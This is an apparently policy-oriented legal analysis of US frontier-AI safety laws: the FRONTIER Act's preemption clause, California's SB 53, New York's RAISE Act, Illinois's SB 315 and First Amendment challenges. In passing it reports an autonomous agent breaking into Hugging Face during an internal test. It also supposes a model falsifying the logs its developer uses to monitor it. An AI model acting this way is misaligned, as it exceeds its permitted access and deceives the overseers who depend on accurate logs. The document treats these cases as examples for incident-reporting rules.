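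These tests would cover some heavily funded companies that the state laws treat as small. A developer that spent $2 billion and earned $30 million a year would count as large under the federal bill but fall far below the states' $500 million threshold. A company with no sales would still escape the heavier duties no matter how much it spent.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. The state laws list subjects that a framework must cover, but the Under Secretary could also specify what counts as adequate coverage of each. The audit requirement closely follows Illinois's, including the limits on auditors' financial interests and the assessment of internal controls. It would begin within a year of enactment.

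The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than the states'. A developer would have 72 hours to report any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Two days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The federal bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident, since it does not exclude loss of control during a test. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

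Federal penalties would also be much larger. A developer could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million. The bill would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue over violations. But if the US attorney general sued over the same conduct, the state's case would stop while the federal one continued. An administration that wanted to protect a company could use that rule to take over a case and settle it cheaply.

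The bill is weaker than state law in other ways. It omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. It also penalizes false statements only in certain documents, such as transparency reports, registration statements and very large developers' reports on how they responded to an outside assessment. The state laws prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

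### Judging whether precautions are good enough

Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, it would report on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including those for models used only inside the company. No state requires this. A compliance auditor could approve a company that followed its own lax threshold for tests on dangerous viruses, as in the earlier example, but the verification organization would have to assess whether the threshold itself was defensible.

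After each report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommended corrections. The organization would then have seven days to say whether it considered the response adequate. The text does not directly require the developer to make the corrections, but regulations could make some of them mandatory. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

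The bill accepts a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a weak standard. Suppose a model is likely to produce $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer could halve the risk for $10 million and chose not to. Under a duty of reasonable care, the developer would have to explain why it skipped such a cheap safeguard.

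The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verification organization's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. This gives the organization a reason to find faults, which Illinois's auditors lack. In most cases, however, people harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the organization, even if it had been careless.

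### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The enacted state laws give no official that power. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would last up to 45 days, and the company could get a hearing and a decision within 40 days of receiving it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

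Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. A company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, but before the order became final it could bring only constitutional claims. That delay might be justified when a model is about to cause mass deaths, but it would be harmful if the Secretary were mistaken.

The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk gives the Secretary considerable discretion. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of sufficient scale. A model might therefore present an imminent catastrophic risk today even if the disaster was unlikely for years. But the bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. That could prevent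 an administration from using less suitable powers, such as export controls, instead.

States would struggle to run this system. Identifying an imminent biological or military threat may require classified information, and fifty states could issue conflicting orders about the same model. These are strong reasons for a federal emergency power, but not for also taking away states' disclosure and audit laws.

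### Section 9 and the word "new"

Under Section 9, the bill's preemption clause, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The bill does not define "new," so it is unclear whether SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would survive.

"New" most naturally refers to time, so states could keep obligations that already existed when Congress passed the bill but could not add more. If Congress wanted to override existing laws too, it could have omitted the word. On this reading, Illinois could enforce its audit requirement, but Massachusetts could not enact one.

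"New" could instead mean additional to the federal duties. A state could then keep an audit rule that matched the federal one but could not require a second audit each year. Or "new" could mean any obligation that developers did not have before a state created it, in which case the ban would block SB 53's main disclosure duties. The word "enforce" gives this last reading some support, because a state enforces laws it already has. But a ban limited to future laws would also need that word, to stop a state from enforcing a law it passed despite the ban.

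The sponsors clearly intended to override existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. Trahan's office also said that these laws would be "federalized." But Congress would vote on the bill rather than the summary, and a court would start with the bill's text. If the sponsors want to displace the three laws, they should delete "new" from the clause or list the laws by name. Otherwise developers might have to wait years for courts to decide which rules apply.

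If Section 9 does override existing laws, it could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The bill has no separate effective date for the section, so preemption would begin on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, so California could lose its reporting rules before the federal ones worked. Delaying Section 9 until the federal duties began would solve this.

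The clause also protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers anyone who trains an AI model, including developers below the federal threshold of 10^26 operations. Section 9 would bar a new state law requiring audits of a small company whose specialized model could design viruses, even though the federal bill would impose no duties on that company. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so the gap could only grow unless Congress amended the act. This is hard to defend as a choice of federal rules over state ones, because these developers would not be subject to either.

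Yet Section 9 does not expressly preempt the kind of state law that developers have opposed most strongly. It covers disclosure, audits and incident reports, but not a duty of reasonable care or a ban on releasing dangerous models. Read literally, it would let a state pass the core of SB 1047 but not another SB 53. A court might still find that a law like SB 1047 conflicted with the federal scheme.

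The savings clauses protect generally applicable laws, most rules on how people use AI, protections for minors and a state's own use of AI. Section 9 would bar the public safety plan in Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, at least if Utah passed the bill after Congress acted, but the state could probably keep the child protection plan. California could probably also keep its protections for employees who report catastrophic risks, because Section 9's transparency provision covers disclosures by developers rather than by their staff.

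### Trahan's floor and an audit example

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. Her stated aim was "to create a federal floor," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She has not yet published the full text. Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Lau and colleagues note that Politico also reported she might proceed without Obernolte.

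Suppose Congress requires large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year. Oregon then requires one every six months, and Ohio one every two years. Maryland also requires one every two years, but its auditors must judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

| Hypothetical state rule | Under a ceiling | Under a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon: audit every six months | Barred | Stands |
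| Ohio: audit every two years | Barred | Overridden |
| Maryland: adequacy audit every two years | Barred | Depends on how the law compares protections |

Each company would undergo one audit a year under a ceiling, but any large developer covered by Oregon's law would need two under a floor. The developer could not easily limit the second audit to Oregon, because the auditor would examine the same framework and models that the company uses everywhere. The strictest state would in effect set the national standard, which the companies want to avoid.

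A floor would therefore not give developers the single standard they have asked for. But the extra burden in this example is one more audit a year, and the public in every state would benefit if that audit found a problem. A ceiling would spare companies the extra audit, but Oregon could not require more if yearly audits proved too infrequent. That is a significant disadvantage, because nobody yet knows how often frontier developers need auditing.

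Maryland's rule shows that Trahan's text will need a precise test for which law is more protective. The rule requires fewer audits than the federal law but more demanding ones, so neither law is clearly more protective overall. Without such a test, a floor could produce as much litigation as the word "new." Congress could specify that each requirement be compared separately, which would let Maryland keep its adequacy audit while the yearly federal compliance audit continued.

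Illinois's SB 315 presents a similar problem. It requires audits as often as the federal bill does, and its audits also cover the state's disclosure rules, but its penalties are much lower. A federal floor would probably leave most of SB 315 in force. Under the original Section 9, whether it survived would depend mainly on what "new" means.

### The Senate draft

Senators negotiated a different exchange in September 2026. Their proposal would give developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. It would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks, such as using a model to design biological or nuclear weapons. The main negotiators were Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who had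 championed the moratorium.

The negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported a few days later that the Secretary of Commerce would also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which relies on private auditors and verifiers.

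A national duty of care would give safety advocates much of what they lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so some might accept preemption in return. But the value of the exchange depended on details the negotiators had not settled, including what counted as reasonable care. States would also lose their own laws even if federal officials never enforced the duty.

Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But on September 14, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign it. In mid-November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) did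 not include the bill among the frontier-safety proposals it discussed.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November and will take control of both chambers in January 2027. They can pass a frontier bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override the veto.

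The result makes it less likely that Congress will bar states from setting stricter standards. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair, has said he would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. He does not oppose all preemption, and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would set a federal floor. Scott Wiener, newly elected to the House, wants federal safety requirements, independently verified standards and fines for companies that violate them.

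Lieu also wants Congress to pass his AI Kill Switch Act before the new members take office. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. It therefore might not cover a case like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

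The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, but by late November Trahan was rewriting the bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3 will have to start again. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants to pass Obernolte's bill, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits.

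They still disagree about what states may add. Democrats have little reason to accept a ceiling now that they control both chambers, and a floor would give Republicans and the companies less of what they want. A temporary ceiling like the one in the June draft might be a compromise, but the House Democrats who rejected it will have more power in January. Congress could also pass the incident-reporting and emergency powers without preempting state laws, and keep debating the rest.

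## How far the state laws differ and what the differences cost

The frontier-model laws of New York and Illinois copy California's definitions almost word for word, and a developer that meets the strictest version of each rule will comply in all three states. Opponents of state AI laws often call them a patchwork, meaning that a company must follow different rules in each state. That description is mostly wrong for the three frontier-model laws, but the argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI. Very few of the state AI bills that the industry counts concern frontier models.

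### The three laws side by side

The table is based on the enacted texts of California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's SB 315.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |
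| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
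| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fees to cover the state's costs | None | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

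Published comparisons can make the laws look more different than they are. KPMG's table, for instance, lists registration and fees as requirements only in Illinois, but New York's act also requires both.

Law firms also disagree about how similar the California and New York laws are. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the required frameworks and transparency reports "identical." Pozza and colleagues call New York's law "another unique state standard," citing its 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster is more accurate about the documents. New York requires more detail in the framework, but a company can satisfy both states by writing one detailed framework.

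The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's SB 53 has no such limit. This makes little difference to a company that sells its model nationwide. SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident twice. The definition in its whistleblower provisions is broader, because it includes theft of a model's weights that damages property but hurts nobody.

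### One incident in three states

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, a large frontier developer finds that one of its models has been falsifying the logs the company uses to monitor it. Nobody was testing for this behavior and the model has harmed nobody, but safety staff conclude that the falsification materially increases catastrophic risk. The company sells the model in all three states. All three laws define this kind of incident in the same words, so the staff have to decide only once whether it qualifies.

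| Due | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, February 2, 9 a.m., only if someone is in imminent danger | Police or another appropriate authority |
| Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday, February 4, 9 a.m. | Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| Tuesday, February 16 | California's Office of Emergency Services |

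A company could use the same incident report in all three states, because each state's reporting system must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company would still have to send the report to four offices, because none of the laws lets a report to one state count in another. All three laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, but New York would still require a copy of each report.

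If the model had put lives in danger, the developer might satisfy every state's 24-hour rule with one call. Each law requires the developer to tell "an authority" suited to the incident, and none says that the authority must be the state's own. The developer should still file the ordinary reports, since the laws do not clearly excuse it from them.

The deadlines are harder to calculate if the company is unsure what happened. Suppose it has strong evidence on Monday but confirms the incident on Friday. New York and Illinois would still require a report by Thursday, because the company had enough facts for a reasonable belief on Monday. California's deadline runs from discovery, which the company could argue took place on Friday, giving it until February 20. The company can avoid a dispute over the discovery date by sending every office the same report on Thursday and amending it later, which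 all three laws allow.

If the company told nobody, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. The combined maximum for a later failure to report would be $7 million. New York's office could also use its rulemaking power to ask for more information after an incident, and the shared text might then not be enough there.

### Conflicts and extra work

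None of the differences in the table prevents a company from obeying all three laws. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state required a developer to publish a document that another ordered it to keep secret. Where one state's rule is stricter, the company can follow that rule everywhere. Where only one state imposes a duty, such as Illinois's audit, the company can perform it without breaking the law in the other two. The three laws allow redactions on the same grounds, so a company can publish a single redacted version of each document.

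The differences create extra work for large developers. They normally have to submit summaries of risk from internal use every quarter, which could require 12 submissions a year instead of four, though the text can be the same. They must also register with New York and Illinois on different schedules and pay a share of both states' costs.

Only the audit is likely to require much new work. The first audits are not due until 2028, so any price is a guess. A $5 million audit would cost just under 1 percent of annual revenue for a company barely large enough to need one, and a much smaller share for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

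If 20 states copied Illinois's law, a developer would have to keep 20 registrations current and send each incident report to 20 sets of officials, but it could still write one framework. The audits are harder to predict. One auditor could examine the same records for every state, but might have to write a separate report certifying compliance with each statute. This duplication is a reasonable argument for a shared filing system or an agreement among states to accept one another's audits, neither of which would require Congress to weaken the duties themselves.

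### What the bill counts measure

The most widely quoted evidence of a patchwork is a count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025. Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, published the figures in its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), using a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10, 2025. No governor had signed a frontier-model law by then, so the 131 laws do not include SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Adding the two of these that governors signed later that year would bring the total to 133, and frontier laws would be 1.5 percent of it.

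In Wagener's breakdown by state, Texas enacted 12 of the 131 laws, and Utah and North Dakota enacted 10 each. California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier laws, together enacted nine.

The number of state AI laws depends heavily on what counts as one. The Transparency Coalition, which favors regulation, counted just over 70 enacted in 2025 by late November, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. It called deepfakes and chatbot safety the most pressing subjects, and noted other laws on AI in health care, insurance and policing. MultiState, which tracks thousands of AI-related bills, says only "a handful" each session concern catastrophic harm from powerful models.

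States can pass many AI laws without those laws conflicting. Wagener predicted that each state could pass two or three AI laws a year, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws," but he gave no example of two existing laws that a company could not both obey.

### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Six months earlier, he had published an estimate of up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). Both estimates add savings on federal contracts to extra tax revenue from economic growth.

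| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in AI adoption due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra yearly output credited to preemption | $120 billion every year | $47 billion in 2026, rising to $659 billion in 2035 |
| Extra federal tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
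| Total over ten years | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

Wagener calculated the $39 billion in contract savings from the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over a decade. He assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption among contractors by 20 percent, and multiplied that by a 15 percent productivity gain to get a 3 percent saving. The 15 percent comes from CCIA's own research on workers who use AI, but he gave no source for the 20 percent.

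The much larger tax figure is more seriously flawed because it credits preemption with the entire economic gain expected from AI. Wagener took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and assumed that the government would collect 17.3 percent of that gain in taxes. His calculation compares an economy with preemption and the full benefit of AI to one with neither. But businesses were already using AI under existing state laws, and his own figure for contractors relies on productivity gains that workers had already achieved.

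Wagener argued that without preemption, state laws would delay "most" of AI's benefits beyond 2035. Even if he were right, the calculation should count only the delayed part. If state laws prevented a tenth of the forecast gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in taxes, and if they prevented a hundredth, about $5.6 billion. CCIA offers no evidence for any particular share. Uniform rules could still help the economy, but the estimate does not measure how much.

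The estimate applies even less to frontier-safety laws. Wagener worried that companies might have to certify different models for different states, build features for each state, and face private lawsuits. None of the three frontier laws requires certification or state-specific features, and none lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking its safety duties. He also mentioned lawsuits by hostile attorneys general, which the frontier laws allow. But those laws apply to the few companies that train frontier models, while the contract savings in his estimate come from the many consultants, accountants and lawyers who use AI tools.

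### Broader laws and Connecticut's SB 5

Other industry cost estimates also concern broader laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a study by the Common Sense Institute, a think tank, which projected that Colorado's original law on AI discrimination, since replaced, would cost the state 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output. That law affected ordinary businesses across the economy. The estimate cannot be applied to SB 53, which places no duties on businesses that merely use AI.

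The opposition to Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law enacted in 2026, shows the industry's concerns more clearly. CCIA opposed the bill at a committee hearing in March. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, signed it after CCIA's state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked him in May to veto it. Sepe warned that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment," according to Broadband Breakfast.

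Differences between states are a more serious problem for laws on the use of AI. A company that sells personnel software in Connecticut, Colorado and California has to account for three rules: one on telling job applicants about AI, one on notice when AI influences important decisions, and one against firing workers by AI alone. It can probably obey all three, but may need different notices and procedures for each, and may not have the legal staff of a company with $500 million in revenue.

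A federal law limited to frontier safety would do little for that software company. The FRONTIER Act would preserve most state rules on how people use AI, so the industry's best evidence of a patchwork supports overriding laws that the bill would mostly leave in place.

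## Whether states have the power to regulate AI developers, and who can take it away

States can regulate AI developers unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. They don't need permission from Congress, because they have general authority to protect their residents' health and safety. The three main arguments against a frontier-model law are that it burdens interstate commerce, that it forces companies to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that federal law already displaces it. The First Amendment argument is the strongest, though it is much stronger against some disclosure duties than others. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a frontier-model law.

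### Interstate commerce and the pork ruling

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that, even where Congress has passed no law, a state may not favor its own businesses over those of other states or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in spaces too small to turn around in. California raises few pigs, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost. The producers objected that one state was in effect deciding how the whole country raised pigs. President Trump makes a similar objection to state AI laws, which he says regulate beyond state borders.

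All nine justices rejected the idea that a law is automatically invalid because it has large effects in other states. By 5 to 4, the Court also dismissed the producers' claim that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, but the majority did not agree on why. Six justices still thought courts could weigh burdens against benefits in some cases, so an AI developer could try the same argument.

Such a challenge would probably lose. SB 53 treats a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco, and writing a safety framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue relatively little. The state's interest in preventing mass deaths is also at least as strong as its interest in the treatment of pigs. The law firm Akerman reached a similar conclusion about Illinois's SB 315, noting that the burden is further reduced because the state is willing to accept an equivalent federal rule.

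Illinois's audit requirement is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it costs companies more, and the burden would grow if many states required separate audits. But a court would consider that the companies subject to it can afford the cost, and duplicate audits are still hypothetical.

SB 53 is weaker than the pork law in one respect, because it is not expressly limited to models that companies develop or sell in California. The pork law applied only to meat sold there. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished an earlier decision striking down an Illinois law that applied to transactions between people with no connection to the state. A frontier developer with no staff or customers in California might therefore have a good objection to SB 53, but such a company would be very unusual. New York's act avoids the problem by requiring a link to the state.

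### Forced disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. A state's chance of successfully defending a disclosure law depends largely on which test the court applies.

| Test | Typical use | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient review | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome |
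| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech, such as facts that matter to buyers or investors | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Noncommercial speech, including opinions on contested subjects | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

The closest AI case concerns AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data and whether it contains copyrighted work. Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between AI models, according to excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate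 First Amendment* (2026).

xAI also argued that publication would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. Bernal found these claims too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would reveal valuable secrets. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

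xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The judges seemed skeptical of its case at a hearing on November 18, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

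Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit had ruled on two California climate laws, and its decision is the best available guide to how it might treat SB 53. One of the laws, SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court let California collect reports on emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, because these are facts about the company that matter to investors. It found that the state probably could not require reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, which concern other people's conduct.

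The court also found that the second law, SB 261, was probably unconstitutional. It requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change. The judges thought this forced companies to predict uncertain events and express subjective views on a political controversy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). They applied strict scrutiny and suggested that California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly. The decision was preliminary and the panel was divided, so either side could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court, as National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) explains.

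SB 53 requires developers to state facts about their own products and to make predictions about what other people will do with them. In a transparency report, a developer might give a model's release date and state that it correctly answered 85 of 100 test questions about dangerous viruses. Those are facts. If the developer also says that the model is unlikely to help anyone cause mass deaths, that is a prediction, which someone challenging the law could compare to a climate-risk report.

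The comparison isn't exact. A developer's risk assessment concerns a product that customers can buy and usually rests on tests of that product. A climate-risk report may require a company to guess how future legislation or public opinion will affect its business. SB 53 also lets a developer conclude that its model poses no serious risk. But SB 261 didn't dictate companies' conclusions either, and the size of AI's catastrophic risks is politically contested.

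The confidential summaries of risk from internal use may be even more vulnerable, because no customer sees them. In 2024, in a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online companies write reports for the state about the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court reached this conclusion even though the reports would be kept from the public. California could answer that whether a model can evade its developer is a technical question, while deciding which content harms children requires a judgment about speech.

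If strict scrutiny applied, California could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would have more trouble proving that voluntary disclosure is not enough. The low openness scores that Newsom's working group cited would help, as would evidence that companies had broken earlier promises.

The First Amendment is the most serious threat to SB 53, but a court could strike down the risk summaries and leave much of the law in force. The framework is probably easier to defend than the risk assessments because it mostly describes a company's own procedures, and incident reports are easier to defend than either.

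A broad ruling for xAI would be more damaging. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the court will apply strict scrutiny to AI disclosures in general, which could endanger all three frontier laws. A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but judges there could find it persuasive.

An audit duty is less exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because hiring an auditor and opening the company's records is conduct rather than speech. Illinois also makes the developer publish a summary of the findings, which is speech, but whether a company ran a test it had promised is a fact about its own operations. A requirement to publish an independent verification organization's opinion on whether a model is safe enough would be easier to challenge. The state could drop that requirement and still require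 the assessment.

California chose disclosure over SB 1047's duty of care partly because disclosure seemed more modest, but the court in the climate case suggested direct regulation as a less restrictive alternative to compelled speech. By that reasoning, a state might sometimes find it easier to defend requiring developers to make a model safer than requiring them to publish an opinion about how safe it is. Developers would still argue that a rule controlling a model's answers restricts their speech, as xAI did in Colorado.

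### The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI safety, so anyone claiming that federal law already displaces SB 53 must rely on an older statute. The administration's main candidate is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1, 2026, to seek comment on its interpretation of Section 5. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect AI systems to try to give accurate answers. A company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to obey a state law. The commission concludes that a state law requiring this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

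The law firm Steptoe points out in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* that this extends deception from false claims about a product to the product's design. Suppose an employer's software ranks women lower because the company mostly hired men in the past. Changing the software to comply with a discrimination law might make it better at identifying good employees, so the commission cannot assume that the original rankings were the accurate ones.

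The commission also weakened its own argument when it acknowledged that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully explaining what its model is designed to do. If so, the company can obey both the state law and Section 5. The commission would then have to show that the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, which is difficult because Congress wrote Section 5 in general terms long before it considered AI.

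The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), argued that the commission cannot preempt state law and that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive. In a comment, the digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signers added a First Amendment objection. They said the statement would let federal officials decide which AI answers are accurate enough, and that its vague terms would help officials pressure companies informally.

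EPIC is right that the statement could not override a state law by itself. A policy statement describes how an agency plans to use its powers and, unlike a rule authorized by Congress, cannot bind companies. Courts would also interpret Section 5 for themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that they should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The statement could still matter if the commission sued a company for following state law, or if a company cited it in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement was still a proposal in late November.

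Even a court that accepted the commission's theory would have little reason to strike down SB 53. The law does not require a developer to change any of its model's answers, and an audit does not change them either. A developer may choose safeguards that make the model refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon, but a refusal is not a false answer, and the company can tell users about it.

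### Congress, agencies and the president

Congress has the clearest power to override state AI laws, because developers do business across state lines. But it must regulate private parties rather than give orders to state governments. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down on that ground a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting.

States could use *Murphy* to challenge a moratorium that imposed no federal duties on developers. Supporters would reply that a moratorium gives companies a right to operate free of certain state rules, as the law deregulating airlines did. The Court approved of that kind of preemption in *Murphy*, so a carefully written moratorium might survive. The FRONTIER Act is easier to defend because it regulates developers directly.

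A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only within the powers Congress gave it. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules, it also tried to stop states from adopting replacements. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that blanket ban in 2019, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce Wiener's net neutrality law. The judges reasoned that an agency that had given up its authority to impose such rules could not stop states from imposing them. If the commission now writes a disclosure standard for AI models, as Trump has asked it to consider, it will have to show that its authority over communications extends to those models.

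The president has no general power to cancel state laws. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order state courts to follow an international court's ruling, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Executive Order 14365 therefore depends on the agencies it directs. The Justice Department can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law is invalid.

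Funding conditions can be more effective because a state may give up its law voluntarily. In 1987, the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and cannot be so severe that states have no real choice. Congress can let an agency set the details, but the agency cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize.

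Denying broadband money to a state over its AI laws would be hard to defend under these rules. The 2021 statute that created the BEAD program does not mention state AI laws. To connect the two, Trump argued in his order that fragmented AI regulation threatens applications that need fast networks. That might justify a funding condition aimed at a law that interfered with broadband, but SB 53 has no obvious effect on whether a rural household gets broadband. The administration's better argument is that Congress left the Commerce Department some discretion over money that states do not need to build networks.

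### Colorado's AI Act

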